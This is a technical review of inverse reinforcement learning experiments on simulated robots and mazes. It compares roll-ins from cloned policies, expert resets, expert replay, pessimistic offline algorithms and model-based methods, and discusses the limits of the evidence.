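Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested the advice to cover π* in two versions of a small U-shaped maze, with a simulated four-legged ant as the learner. For FILTER and GUITAR, the program began every practice episode by resetting the ant directly to a recorded state, without roll-ins. Each dataset came from 100,000 state-action pairs, so these experiments test the choice of starting states but not learning from few demonstrations.

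In one version, the expert walks from the start to the goal along an upper corridor. In the learner's maze, a block next to the start closes this corridor, but a lower corridor, which was closed to the expert, is open. FILTER reset the ant to the expert's states, while GUITAR reset it to states recorded from a policy trained in the learner's maze. MM used the normal start.

GUITAR was the only one of the three to solve the maze. The layout suggests that expert resets failed because most of the upper corridor remains beyond the block and still leads to the goal. An ant placed there can learn to walk the rest of the way, but this does not help an ant at the normal start, which has to go down instead of up. A plot in the slides by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues shows the algorithms over about 1.25 million environment steps.

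The result depends on some choices that made the task easier. The offline policy had already learned to solve the learner's maze, and an engineer would rarely have such a policy in advance. The cloning baselines, trained on the expert's data alone or mixed with the offline data, did poorly, but a clone of the offline policy alone might have solved the maze without any IRL. The learned reward also used only the ant's horizontal position. With the vertical position included, it could have penalised the ant for taking the only open route. All the IRL algorithms shared this restricted reward, so it does not explain the difference between them.

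FILTER might have done better with a mixture of expert resets and normal starts, which gave good results on walking robots in earlier work. But MM used only normal starts and also failed, so adding normal starts to FILTER might not have been enough.

In the other version, the maze is unchanged but the learner's episodes end after 50 steps, before the ant can reach the second half. GUITAR reset the ant only to states from the first corridor and learned faster than FILTER, which also reset it to states it could not reach in time. The advantage was smaller than in the blocked maze. This test is closer to what an engineer could do, because the extra data came from the same expert policy, cut off at the time limit. An engineer with some idea of which expert states the robot cannot reach could discard them without needing a second policy.

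### Robots with altered bodies

For the test with altered bodies, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues changed the simulated Ant and Humanoid after collecting the expert's data. On Ant, they made the leg segments 38 percent larger and shifted the joint ranges by 10 degrees. On Humanoid, they enlarged the right thigh by 50 percent, the right foot by a third and the left lower arm by 29 percent, and changed the joint ranges of the hips and left knee. They describe these as changes in link length, but the default values match the limb radii in the standard robot files, so the limbs probably became thicker, not longer.

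The experiment used 100,000 pairs from the original expert and another 100,000 from a policy trained on the altered body. GUITAR took its starting states from the second set and learned faster than MM, while the cloning baselines did poorly. The comparison left out FILTER because expert resets were impossible. It therefore shows that good starting states are better than none, but not that they are better than the expert's.

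It is also unclear how GUITAR reached those states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe resets to the offline data, but elsewhere in their implementation details they say that the simulated robot experiments used roll-ins with a cloned policy and only the maze experiments used true resets. If the altered robots used roll-ins, the speed-up is encouraging evidence that a clone trained on plenty of data from the right body can replace a reset.

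As in the blocked maze, the offline policy had already learned the task. A more realistic source would be an older controller that makes the same robot walk badly. The robot might still pass through most of the postures a good gait needs, but these experiments did not test this.

### Short and long routes through a large maze

Even when the learner can follow the expert everywhere, it may not need all of the expert's states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this on two tasks in a large ant maze from D4RL, a public collection of reinforcement learning datasets. They split the recorded trajectories into short ones (under 500 steps) and long ones (500 or more). The ant started practice from the states in one group, while the reward update still used the full dataset.

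Over ten runs, resetting to states from the short trajectories worked about as well as resetting to states from all of them. The learner failed to solve the maze when it was reset to states from the long trajectories. Plots of the recorded positions show that the short trajectories are more concentrated near the goals.

Full coverage is therefore unnecessary in practice, even though the theorems require it. If the short trajectories omit even one state in the full data, their coverage coefficient is infinite, and the bound cannot explain their success. Working backwards from the goal, as in the tree, explains it better, because the short trajectories supply more starts near the goal. The coefficient weights every state equally, although a mistake in an open corridor may add a few steps while a mistake at a junction may make the whole episode fail.

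The two groups may differ in more than length. Some trajectories may be long because the ant wandered or got stuck, and practising from those states could be less useful regardless of where they are in the state space. A control with random subsets of equal size would separate the effects of coverage and quality.

Cloning may also have filled some of the gaps. As in Swamy and colleagues' maze experiments, every IRL run began with cloning and kept a cloning term during training. Here the initial cloning ran for 10,000 steps on the full expert dataset. An ant that practised only from short trajectories could therefore have learned from the recorded actions what to do in states it never started from.

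## The test on Ant, Hopper and Humanoid, and where cloning fails

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested whether roll-ins speed up IRL when every episode has to begin at the normal start. They used three simulated robots in MuJoCo. Hopper is one jointed leg that moves by jumping, Ant has four legs, and Humanoid has two legs, two arms and a torso.

The test compared MM, which uses no roll-ins, with FILTER, which uses the expert-only clone, and GUITAR, which uses the clone trained on expert and offline data. Both clones also ran on their own as baselines.

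Espinosa-Dice and colleagues trained each IRL algorithm for a million steps. They repeated every run with five random seeds and reported the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores.

### A few seconds of expert data

The expert data for each robot came from part of a single episode and was the smallest amount from which MM could still learn. The table adds the size of each robot's state and the simulated time the recording covers, both for the standard version of the task.

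| Robot | Numbers in the state | Torques | Expert pairs | Share of a 1,000-step episode | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 600 | 60% | 4.8 s |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 50 | 5% | 2.5 s |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 100 | 10% | 1.5 s |

Hopper, the smallest robot, needed by far the most pairs, but the gap is smaller when measured in time. One step lasts 0.008 seconds for Hopper and 0.05 seconds for Ant, so Hopper's 600 pairs cover less than twice as much movement as Ant's 50. Ant's state is also simpler than it looks, because 84 of its 111 numbers are contact forces.

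This choice of data ensures that MM learns on all three robots, so the test can show whether roll-ins speed up learning, but not whether they enable a learner to succeed where it would otherwise fail. The minimum is also imprecise because Espinosa-Dice and colleagues do not define how well MM had to perform. The same criterion gave 100 pairs for Ant in an earlier draft and 50 in the published paper. If they reported the same MM runs that they used to find the minimum, MM may look slightly better than it is, because lucky runs would have led them to choose a smaller amount of data.

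They do not say which part of the episode they recorded. This matters because every roll-in begins at the normal start, and a clone that has seen only steady walking may not know how to get a standing robot moving.

In the offline data, random actions replaced the expert's 25 percent of the time on Ant but only 5 percent on Hopper and Humanoid. At 5 percent, the data are close to extra demonstrations. The implementation details do not give the number of offline pairs. If there were thousands, GUITAR's clone was trained on plenty of nearly expert data, and only the reward comparison relied on a few seconds of recording. FILTER used only the expert's pairs, so it is the better test of learning from little data.

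### What happened on each robot

On Humanoid, cloning performed poorly and the modified starting states gave no observable benefit. Across the three robots, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues found that IRL performed better when the cloned policy used for its roll-ins performed better. They interpret this as support for their coverage theory.

Espinosa Dice and colleagues had presented the work under an earlier title at a workshop in 2024. A draft with that title has more detail on the separate algorithms and also includes the two-legged robot Walker. In that draft, FILTER did not outperform MM on Ant, Humanoid or Walker, where the clone performed poorly. GUITAR consistently outperformed both methods.

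Hopper is not on the list of failures, so FILTER presumably had an advantage over MM there. This makes Hopper the only robot for which the expert's pairs alone seem to have produced a useful clone.

On Ant, FILTER gained nothing from a clone trained on 100 expert pairs, while GUITAR benefited from its mixed clone. The published test used half as many expert pairs on Ant, 50, which is unlikely to have improved the expert-only clone. Any benefit from roll-ins on Ant therefore probably depends on the offline data.

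### Two results for Humanoid

On Humanoid, GUITAR outperforms MM and FILTER in the draft, but the published paper reports no observable benefit from either kind of roll-in. Both versions used 100 expert pairs. The only relevant setting known to have changed is the share of random actions in Humanoid's offline data, which fell from 25 percent to 5 percent.

This change should have helped GUITAR. The draft describes data with 25 percent random actions as low-quality and data with 5 percent as high-quality. A policy that takes fewer random actions should stay closer to the expert's states, so by the coverage argument the cleaner data should help more.

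One possible explanation is that the clone learned from the noisier data how to regain its balance. When a random torque pushes the robot off balance, the expert has to correct its posture, and the data include that correction. With 5 percent random actions, there are fewer corrections to learn from. The noise can also hurt performance, because a clone that averages the recorded actions applies weaker torques. Training clones at several noise levels would show which effect is larger on Humanoid, and the simplest measurement would be how long each one stays upright.

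The difference could also be due to chance, or to code changes that made MM stronger. The published result deserves more weight because the draft still contains editing notes and a reversed inequality. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to conclude that roll-ins cannot help Humanoid.

### What five runs can detect

With five runs, the usual way of computing an interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three. This protects the result against a single unusual run, but it can hide a real effect. If roll-ins turned one of the five runs from a failure into a success, the interquartile mean might not change at all.

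Suppose that Humanoid scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1,000 points. The mean of five runs would have a standard error of about 450 points, and the difference between two algorithms' means would have a standard error of about 630. Such a comparison could easily miss a true advantage of 600 points. At 5 points for each step the agent stays upright, that is about 120 extra steps before a fall.

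The pattern across robots is also weak evidence. With only three robots, a ranking by the clone's score would completely match a ranking by the benefit from roll-ins one time in six, even if the two were unrelated. Each robot has two clones, which gives six pairs of scores, but the pairs aren't all independent because a robot's two clones share its body, its expert and part of their data.

### When the clone falls first

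A poor clone can also make FILTER's training almost the same as MM's. If Humanoid's clone falls after 100 steps, the learner takes over in only about one roll-in in ten. With the draft's equal mix of normal and roll-in starts, 100 episodes then give the learner 50 normal starts and about five from roll-ins.

In that case, only 9 percent of the learner's practice would begin from a modified state. We would expect FILTER to perform about as well as MM, or slightly worse if the step count includes the clone's steps. Such a result would show that this way of choosing roll-ins fails with a poor clone, though the learner might still benefit from the states the clone did reach.

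Ant may be less affected, because its episode ends only if the torso leaves a fairly wide range of heights. A badly controlled ant can often stay within that range, so the learner can still take over, though perhaps from an awkward position. A badly controlled humanoid usually falls, which ends the episode. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues do not report how many roll-ins lasted until the learner took over, although a program could easily count them.

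### Do roll-ins fail where they are most needed?

The Humanoid result suggests a general argument against roll-ins. Expert resets speed up learning because they let the learner practise in states a good policy visits. A roll-in can supply those states only if the clone reaches them, and clones tend to be poor when the task is difficult and data are scarce. If this is right, roll-ins are least effective on the tasks where the learner most needs help.

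The argument is strongest for tasks with separate stages. DCIL-II extracts a sequence of goals from a demonstration and trains one policy to reach them in turn. It resets the learner to demonstrated states so that it can practise each goal separately. *Single-Reset Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* (2024), which presents a newer version of the method, explains that the later goals become difficult to train for if the learner can reset to only one state.

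A learner in this method can also reach one goal in a way that makes the next unreachable, for instance by arriving too fast. A clone creates the same problem if it leaves the robot in a plausible posture but already toppling. This method is not IRL and does not use cloned roll-ins, so it supports the claim that later starting states matter but does not test whether a clone can provide them.

Walking depends less on later starts. MM learned on all three robots without them, and a steady gait repeats the same postures. The learning algorithm in these experiments also discounts rewards by 2 percent per step, so a reward 50 steps away (three quarters of a second for Humanoid) counts for 36 percent of its value, and one 200 steps away counts for less than 2 percent. The learner therefore mainly has to find actions that keep it moving well over the next few moments, which it can often practise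 near the beginning of an episode.

### A poor score is not always poor coverage

A roll-in can reach only the states its clone visits, so the clone's quality matters. The clone's score may not be the right measure of that quality, particularly on Humanoid.

Humanoid's true reward gives 5 points per step for staying upright and much less for walking at a moderate speed. A clone that stands still for 1,000 steps would therefore score close to 5,000, but it would give the learner almost no walking postures to start from. A clone that walks well at one metre per second for 100 steps and then falls would score only a little over 600. It could still be the better source of starting states, because the learner could take over in mid-stride.

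The experimenters could have measured coverage directly, because only the learner was restricted to scarce expert data and they still had the expert's policy. They could have recorded 100,000 expert states for evaluation only and compared them with the states in which each clone handed over control. Comparing states at several times in the episode would also have shown whether the clone visited the right postures before it fell.

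### What makes a robot hard to clone

Humanoid's size cannot be the only reason cloning does poorly on it. A Humanoid clone has to map 376 numbers to 17 torques using 100 examples, but the draft also reports poor cloning on Walker, which has only 17 numbers in its state and six torques, and had 300 expert pairs.

The amount of data fits the draft's results better. The expert-only clone apparently worked on Hopper, which had 600 pairs, and did poorly on the three robots with 100 or 300. But Espinosa Dice and colleagues chose, for each robot, the smallest amount from which the baseline IRL algorithms could still learn, so either more data or an easier cloning problem could explain Hopper's result.

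Another possible explanation is that Hopper's recording covers more of the episode. If every recording begins at the start of the episode, 60 percent of randomly chosen hand-over times on Hopper fall within the recorded stretch, compared with 10 percent on Humanoid and 5 percent on Ant. Humanoid's clone therefore has to continue well past the last state it saw in training for most of its roll-ins, while Hopper's often does not. Hopper might benefit more from roll-ins for this reason, even if all the clones made mistakes at the same rate.

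Instability also matters. Ant has four legs and can survive many poor actions, while one bad step can end an episode for Humanoid. Testing only at MM's minimum cannot separate these causes, because the robot and the amount of data change together. An experiment could separate them by training clones for each robot on several recording lengths and measuring both their prediction error and how long they stay upright.

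The mixed clone's poor performance on Humanoid is harder to explain because the size of GUITAR's offline dataset is not given. The data came from a policy that took the expert's action 95 percent of the time. If the dataset was large, a shortage of demonstrations is not the main reason roll-ins failed. If it was small, GUITAR was a weaker test of offline data than its name suggests.

### Where a learner needs the most help

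Humanoid is probably the hardest of the three robots to clone, but MM could already learn to control it from 100 expert pairs. So the test does not cover the case where ordinary IRL fails and roll-ins are the only available substitute for a reset.

Large mazes are a better example of that case. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which IRL from the normal start did not solve the large ant mazes. In their own maze experiments, they reset the ant directly to recorded states instead of using roll-ins. They have not shown whether a clone could get the ant far enough through the maze to replace those resets.

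The draft describes plans for a large-maze test with one successful demonstration of 1,000 pairs. According to its summary, GUITAR won on four of the five environments, and according to the text, it had a consistent advantage on the robots. If it won on all four robots, the maze was the exception. That result would still be uncertain evidence about roll-ins, because the draft mentions them only in its settings for the robots.

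Roll-ins also help little where cloning is excellent, because an engineer can skip IRL and directly use a clone that completes the task as well as the expert. They are most promising when the clone reaches many useful states but makes too many mistakes to finish the task reliably, as may be the case on Hopper. The general argument about the danger of relying on a poor clone is correct, but three robots are too few to show over what range of clone quality roll-ins are useful.

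### The missing comparison with real resets

The results for these robots include no run with real expert resets, although the simulator would have allowed one. This is the main reason the Humanoid result is hard to interpret. If resets to the 100 recorded states sped up learning, the clone would be the likely cause of the failure. If they didn't, the starting states probably weren't what limited the learner, and a better clone might not have helped.

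In earlier work, Swamy and colleagues found that real resets helped on Hopper and Walker, but they supplied 25 demonstrations per robot and did not test Humanoid. Their results do not show how well resets to states from one and a half seconds of Humanoid data would work.

A further comparison could use the expert for roll-ins. Its states would follow the right distribution, but reaching them would still take steps in the environment. The difference between expert roll-ins and real resets would mainly reflect the extra steps needed to reach the states and the short length of the recording. The difference between expert and cloned roll-ins would measure the effect of the clone's mistakes. This method couldn't be used on a new robot with only recorded data, but it would be a simple control in a simulation where the expert's policy is available.

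### Shorter roll-ins

A clone that cannot walk for a whole episode may still walk for half a second, so the program could pick a hand-over time from that short range instead of from all 1,000 steps. In the example where the clone falls after 100 steps, a limit of 80 steps would mean that the learner takes over before the clone falls in every roll-in. Half of the practice episodes would then begin with a roll-in, compared with 9 percent under the original rule, and the average roll-in would last 40 steps.

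The limit should leave some margin before the fall. A robot that will hit the ground in five steps may already be impossible to save, and practising from there would waste training time. Half of the clone's typical time upright might be a reasonable limit, and that time can be measured without knowing the true reward. The length of the recording is another simple limit, because the clone has no examples from later times.

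On Humanoid, short roll-ins could let the learner practice the first stride before it can start walking by itself. The advantage would probably be temporary, because once the learner stays upright longer than the clone, its own episodes cover the early states and later ones. Short roll-ins may therefore speed up early training without changing the final score.

Jump-start reinforcement learning adjusts the length of its roll-ins during training, but with a known reward. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of short roll-ins in IRL and no replication of the experiment on Ant, Hopper and Humanoid. The only other paper ML Anthology lists for the first author, Nicolas Espinosa-Dice, is *Scaling Offline RL via Efficient and Expressive Shortcut Models* (2025), on offline reinforcement learning.

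A direct test could compare limits of 25, 50, 100 and 1,000 steps on Humanoid, with MM as the baseline and the same total number of environment steps for every run. Ten or more seeds would make a small benefit easier to detect. The experiment should also record how often the learner gets control and how long it then stays upright. If the result is negative, researchers could use these records to tell whether the clone fell too soon or the starting states did not help.

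## Using demonstrations without resets or roll-ins

A robot that always starts from standing can still learn about mid-stride states it has never reached, because the expert's recordings include what happened there. Several methods use these recordings directly in the inner loop, either by mixing them with the learner's own data or by keeping the learner close to the expert's actions. Others build a model of the robot in which training can start from any state. All of these methods work with only start-state access, but most of their experiments date from 2024 and used far more expert data than the roll-in test.

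### Competing with the expert

The inner loop of ordinary IRL looks for the best policy under each new reward, which is more than imitation requires. In an example adapted from Ren and colleagues, a tree has four leaves and the expert always goes to the leftmost one. Each reward gives 1 point there and 2 points at one of the other leaves. To find the best policy, the inner loop has to find the leaf with 2 points, but the next reward update moves those points to another leaf. A learner that always went to the leftmost leaf would earn as much as the expert under every reward.

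Ren and colleagues therefore ask the inner loop only to keep up with the expert, on average over the whole run. If training produces rewards r₁ to rₙ and policies π₁ to πₙ, the quantity that matters is the average shortfall,

(1/n) × sum over i of [J(expert, rᵢ) − J(πᵢ, rᵢ)].

They prove that the average of the n policies loses at most this shortfall plus H times the *regret* of the reward updates. Regret is how much more, per step, the best single reward in hindsight would have separated the expert from the learner than the rewards the outer loop chose did.

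The proof starts from the imitation game's guarantee that the learner loses no more under the true reward than under the worst reward in the class. The definition of regret then limits how far that worst-case loss can exceed the average shortfall under the chosen rewards. With H = 1,000, an average shortfall of 20 points and a regret of 0.03 per step, the loss is at most 20 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 50 points.

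Earlier proofs by Swamy and colleagues required the learner to match the expert in every round. The requirement here is weaker, because the learner can make up for a bad round by outperforming the expert in others. PSDP and NRPI both meet this requirement but need arbitrary resets, so Ren and colleagues looked for algorithms that meet it without such resets.

The theorem assumes the expert's average reward is known, so the sampling error in the reward comparison adds to this loss, whichever inner loop the program uses.

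### Mixing expert and learner data

The simplest of these algorithms is HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation). Like SAC, it trains two networks, a policy and a *critic*. The critic estimates the Q-value, which is the total reward that will follow an action in a given state. For each stored transition, the critic's training target is the immediate reward plus its own estimate of the next state's value.

HyPE trains both networks on a mixture of learner and expert transitions. The critic can learn from the expert's transitions that a mid-stride posture is valuable, even if the robot has never reached one. When the robot later gets near that posture, the critic already assigns higher values to the actions that lead there.

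For the theory, Ren and colleagues use an existing algorithm for mixed data, HyQ, in the inner loop. After M iterations of HyQ, the loss is at most of the order of

H²/√M + H × regret.

Ignoring constant factors, reducing the first term to H takes about H² iterations, or a million for H = 1,000. Rewards here lie between −1 and 1, so a loss of H is still half of the worst possible loss. Reducing the term to a tenth of H would take 100 million iterations. The guarantee also requires that updating any critic in the class gives another critic in the class, and that the environment has a fairly simple structure. It has no term for the number of demonstrations, so it can't be used to judge the effect of a small dataset.

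In the main experiments, each algorithm received 64 demonstrations of Ant, Hopper, Humanoid or Walker. As in the earlier tests of FILTER, random actions sometimes replaced the learner's. Over ten runs of a million steps, HyPE approached the expert's performance much faster than MM, behavioral cloning and FILTER, which resets the learner to expert states. HyPE's lead was larger on the more difficult robots. Ren and colleagues suspect that HyPE did better than FILTER because it uses the expert's actions and FILTER does not.

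They also repeated the comparison with only five demonstrations, and HyPE was still the fastest of the model-free IRL methods, which do not learn to predict the robot's next state. But five full demonstrations contain up to 5,000 pairs, 50 to 100 times as many as were used for Humanoid and Ant in the roll-in test.

If 50 pairs filled half of each 256-transition batch, each pair would appear between two and three times per batch on average. At one update per environment step, a million steps would use each pair about 2.6 million times. HyPE has some protection against overfitting because the other half of the batch contains the results of the robot's own actions in nearby states. HyPE also doesn't need a policy that can already walk to those states. These are good reasons to test it on Humanoid, but they don't show that it would work.

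### Using the expert's next action

Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, study a similar mixture, which they call expert replay. They also change the critic's target, a modification they call *expert Q bootstrapping*.

A critic normally values the next state by asking what the current policy would do there. Early in training the policy chooses badly, so even a good expert posture gets a low value. The recording, however, also contains the action the expert took next. With s′ as the next state, a_E as the expert's next action and a_L as the learner's, the new estimate is

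V(s′) = α log(exp(Q(s′, a_E)/α) + exp(Q(s′, a_L)/α)),

where α sets how sharply the formula favours the better action. (This α is unrelated to FILTER's share of resets.) Suppose α = 1 and the critic gives the expert's action 10 points and the learner's 6. The formula gives 10.02, so the learner's poor choice hardly lowers the value of the state. If both actions are worth 10, it gives 10.69. This small bonus applies only in expert states and may draw the learner towards them.

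Wu and Choudhury tested both changes in a seven-level tree with 10 or 15 branches at each node, where every step along the leftmost path earns a reward. Both helped more with 15 branches, where the path is harder to find by chance. Q bootstrapping helped most when they slowed the policy's learning, because the policy then lagged furthest behind what the critic had learned.

They also tested the two changes on simulated robots. The table gives the number of training iterations needed to reach 90 percent of the expert's performance.

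| Robot | IRL alone | With expert replay | With replay and Q bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | more than 200 | 140 | 19 |
| HalfCheetah | 331 | 299 | 180 |
| Walker | more than 438 | 207 | 98 |
| Ant | more than 284 | 165 | 121 |

Replay alone barely helped on HalfCheetah, while Q bootstrapping made a large difference on Hopper. Each iteration takes 5,000 steps of practice and apparently another 10,000 to collect data for the reward update, so even Hopper's 19 iterations may add up to 285,000 steps.

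The benefit also depended on how the outer loop measured the difference between expert and learner. When the outer loop used one such measure on Walker, Q bootstrapping reduced the measured difference but did not improve the learner's performance.

According to a later paper by Wu and others, the method has no performance guarantee, and the experiments used 16 demonstrations per robot. With one recording of 50 pairs, the program would have the expert's next action for only 49 of them. The value of the last state would depend entirely on what the learner can do from there. If the robot always falls soon afterwards, the critic will learn a low value for that state, which will lower its estimates for the earlier states.

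### Recovering from slips

Wu and Choudhury show how mixing in expert data differs from cloning, using a modified version of their tree. At each node, the learner's chosen action has a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random one. The learner can also move back up to the previous node, but the demonstrations contain no such random actions, so they include no examples of going back.

If the descent takes seven moves, a clone completes it without a random action only 21 percent of the time, since 0.8⁷ is about 0.21. If a random action takes it onto another branch, it has no recorded action to copy. A learner with expert replay can learn to go back from one successful move upwards, because its critic already assigns a high value to the node above from the demonstrations. In the experiment, this learner returned to the expert's path and earned more reward than the clone.

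A walking robot could similarly learn to return to the expert's gait after a stumble. Recovery is harder for the robot, though, because no single action undoes a stumble. The robot has to find a sequence of torques that ends near a recorded posture, and with only 50 recorded postures, it has few to return to.

### Pessimism about untried actions

Expert transitions show what happened after the expert's action but not what would have happened after any other. A critic can therefore overestimate an untried action, and the learner has to try it to discover the error. In a large tree, this could mean trying every branch off the expert's path.

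*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with algorithms from offline reinforcement learning, which learn from a fixed dataset. These algorithms cannot correct their mistakes by experiment, so they give low values to actions the data do not support. In the tree, they give every branch off the expert's path a low value, so the learner goes left without searching the others.

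The resulting method still runs the learner in the environment, using the new episodes to update the reward and adding them to the policy's training data. These data soon include the learner's own mistakes and recoveries, so the learner is not limited to the states in the demonstrations.

Wu and colleagues tried four offline algorithms in the inner loop. CQL directly lowers the values of unsupported actions, and LB-SAC trains several critics and uses the lower estimates. IQL and AWAC train the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those to which the critic assigns high values. The next table gives the average number of iterations until the learner maintained 90 percent of the expert's performance for five consecutive iterations. The baseline is SAC with expert replay.

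| Inner loop | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with expert replay | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Pessimistic algorithms were faster in 14 of the 16 comparisons, although AWAC's small lead on Hopper is well within the variation between runs. No algorithm was best in every environment. IQL took six iterations on Walker but nearly twice as many as the baseline on HalfCheetah, so an engineer with a new robot could not know which to choose.

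The experiments favour the pessimistic algorithms in two ways. First, they used about 64 demonstrations per robot without added noise, and Ren and colleagues note that cloning alone can match the expert under those conditions. The very fast results for IQL and AWAC may therefore come more from copying the expert than from better exploration. Second, Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rates of the offline algorithms for each robot but used the same rate for the baseline on all four. Each result averages only three or four runs.

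The difference between pessimism and cloning was clearer in two further tests. In the small U-shaped ant maze, IRL with CQL reached 97 percent of the expert's performance, compared with 74 percent for cloning and 21 percent for SAC with expert replay. On HalfCheetah with a one percent chance of a random action at each step, CQL peaked at 107 percent and SAC at 100 percent, while cloning reached 78 percent. Pessimism helped most in the maze, where exploration is hard, and made little difference to how well the robot recovered from random actions.

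Wu and colleagues do not prove a bound for their method, and they doubt that pessimism suits a learner that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour and must take a different route. Pessimism could also be a problem with very small datasets. With 50 expert pairs, nearly all the data would soon come from the learner, and early on most of it would show the robot falling. An algorithm that avoids actions not covered by its data might then be slow to try the ones that keep the robot upright.

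### Pulling the learner towards the demonstrations

*Cloning regularisation* penalises the policy during training when its actions differ from the demonstrations. The simplest version applies this penalty only in the recorded states. Ren and colleagues included it as a baseline, adding the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's to MM's usual training. They tried six weights between 0.5 and 10 and kept the one with the best average performance on each robot. HyPE still learned faster. For Humanoid and Walker, the best weight was 0.5, the lowest they tried, so a weaker penalty might have worked better.

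A different version trains a clone first and penalises the learner for departing from it in any state, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This lets the expert influence the learner in states outside the recordings, but it also passes on the clone's mistakes. If a Humanoid clone topples after 100 steps, the penalty will favour the actions that make it topple. Ren and colleagues point out another risk. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a clone that averages them walks into the obstacle, and the penalty pushes the learner to do the same.

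With 50 state-action pairs, the version that uses only recorded states is safer because it directly affects few states, and the learned reward can shape the policy elsewhere. The weight would still be hard to choose without the true reward, because a learner that copies all 50 actions perfectly may not be able to walk.

Work from 2025 offers ways to limit the damage from bad guidance, although mostly in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Hybrid-AIRL* is an exception that learns a reward, adding supervised guidance from the expert to adversarial IRL. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (2025) computes the cloning penalty on expert data but trains the critic only on the learner's own experience, whereas HyPE uses expert transitions to train the critic. Excluding expert data keeps a few much-repeated expert pairs from distorting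 the critic, but it also removes the early information those pairs give about valuable states.

*Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that follows demonstrations selectively, based on their predicted performance. This would be useful with a poor clone, since the learner could ignore the clone where it is likely to fall. However, the method appears to rely on a reward supplied by the task. In IRL, the learned reward keeps changing, so advice that looks good in one round may look bad in the next.

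*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the newest theoretical result, for a method that combines a KL penalty on the policy with a penalty on the reward. With K practice episodes and N demonstrations, the error is at most on the order of 1/K + 1/N. Reducing the 1/N term tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations, whereas a 1/√N term would require a hundred times as many.

But this error includes the penalties and assumes their strength stays fixed. A learner can optimize this penalized objective perfectly and still earn less true reward than the expert, for instance if the KL penalty pulls it towards a bad clone of the expert. N counts whole demonstrations, so the result does not apply to a recording of 50 steps.

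### Practising inside a learned model

A program can learn to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. It can then start this *dynamics model* in any state it likes, even if no one can do the same with the robot. HyPER (Hybrid Policy Emulation with Resets), the model-based algorithm of Ren and colleagues, uses such a model to bring back expert resets:

1. Run the current policy on the robot from the normal start, and update the reward.
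2. Train the model on a mixture of these episodes and the demonstrations.
3. Place the learner in expert states inside the model and train its policy there.

The trial and error takes place in the model, so the robot only has to supply data for the model and the reward. Ren and colleagues ran HyPER on the walking robots for 150,000 real steps, compared with a million for the other IRL methods, and it still learned faster than the baselines.

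HyPER's loss is at most

(ε_π + 2√ε_M)H² + H × regret,

where ε_π is the average error in training the policy and ε_M measures how far the model's predictions differ from what the robot really does. With H = 1,000, keeping the model's contribution below 100 points requires ε_M to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, because small errors build up over a long simulated episode. In practice the simulated episodes on the walking robots were at most 25 steps long, so errors had less time to grow.

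The large ant mazes gave the clearest evidence for training in a model. MM and FILTER earned no reward there, even though FILTER reset the ant to expert states. HyPE earned some reward, but less than cloning, which it beat only when it had real resets. HyPER matched that result without real resets, and reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. HyPER's resets inside the model moved gradually from the end of the expert's route towards the start, much as PSDP works backwards.

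These mazes came with almost a million expert transitions. Ren and colleagues plotted smaller samples and found that 10,000 or 25,000 transitions left parts of the maze nearly empty, so they trained the model on 80,000 before the learner started. HyPER also did badly on the walking robots with only five demonstrations, which they attribute to how hard it is to learn an accurate model from so little data.

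Having few demonstrations causes a problem for HyPER that it does not cause for real resets. When the learner starts in an expert state and tries a new action, the recordings show only what followed the expert's action there. On a real robot, the outcome could be observed. HyPER has to predict it with a model, and the prediction may be badly wrong if the learner has never been near that state. With 50 pairs, HyPER could restart the learner in 50 mid-stride postures, but at first the model would have very little data on what happens next in any of them. Ren and colleagues suggest training the model on other data, such as recordings of different tasks or of a worse controller on the same robot.

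A later theoretical paper, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), also finds that learning a model through interaction reduces the number of demonstrations needed if the class of possible rewards is small. Cloning is preferable if the expert's policy is simple and deterministic but the environment is complex and highly random. A simulated legged robot is closer to the case where learning a model is preferable, because its movements are mostly predictable and its controller is complicated.

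### Correcting a clone with a learned model

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to correct a clone while it runs. The system, SAILOR, controls simulated robot arms from camera images. The clone proposes the next eight actions. A planner then makes 256 random changes to the plan, simulates each changed plan in the model and scores the outcome with a learned reward and critic. The planner repeats this with changes closer to the best ones. SAILOR carries out only the first action of the final plan, then starts again from the new camera image.

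The clone runs the first training episodes alone, using about a fifth of the interaction budget. These episodes give the model and the reward examples of the clone's mistakes to train on. The full system then collects more episodes, and the clone is regularly retrained on the corrected actions so that it needs less correction later. This retraining works like DAgger, with the planner in place of a human expert.

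SAILOR outperformed its clone on all 12 tasks at every dataset size that Jain and colleagues tested, with three runs per task, and its lead was particularly large when data were scarce. The clone's performance levelled off at around 100 demonstrations, and it was still behind with 200, about ten times as many as SAILOR had. SAILOR also beat a model-free IRL method that updated the same kind of clone directly and had five times as much interaction.

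This is the strongest recent evidence that a learned model can make up for missing demonstrations, and it goes further than HyPER's experiments, which did not use camera images. But the advantage may not carry over to walking. A robot arm that misses its grip can often try again, whereas a humanoid may have a fraction of a second to prevent a fall. The planner also searches only for small corrections, so if the clone's plan is far from one that would keep the robot upright, all 256 changes may fail.

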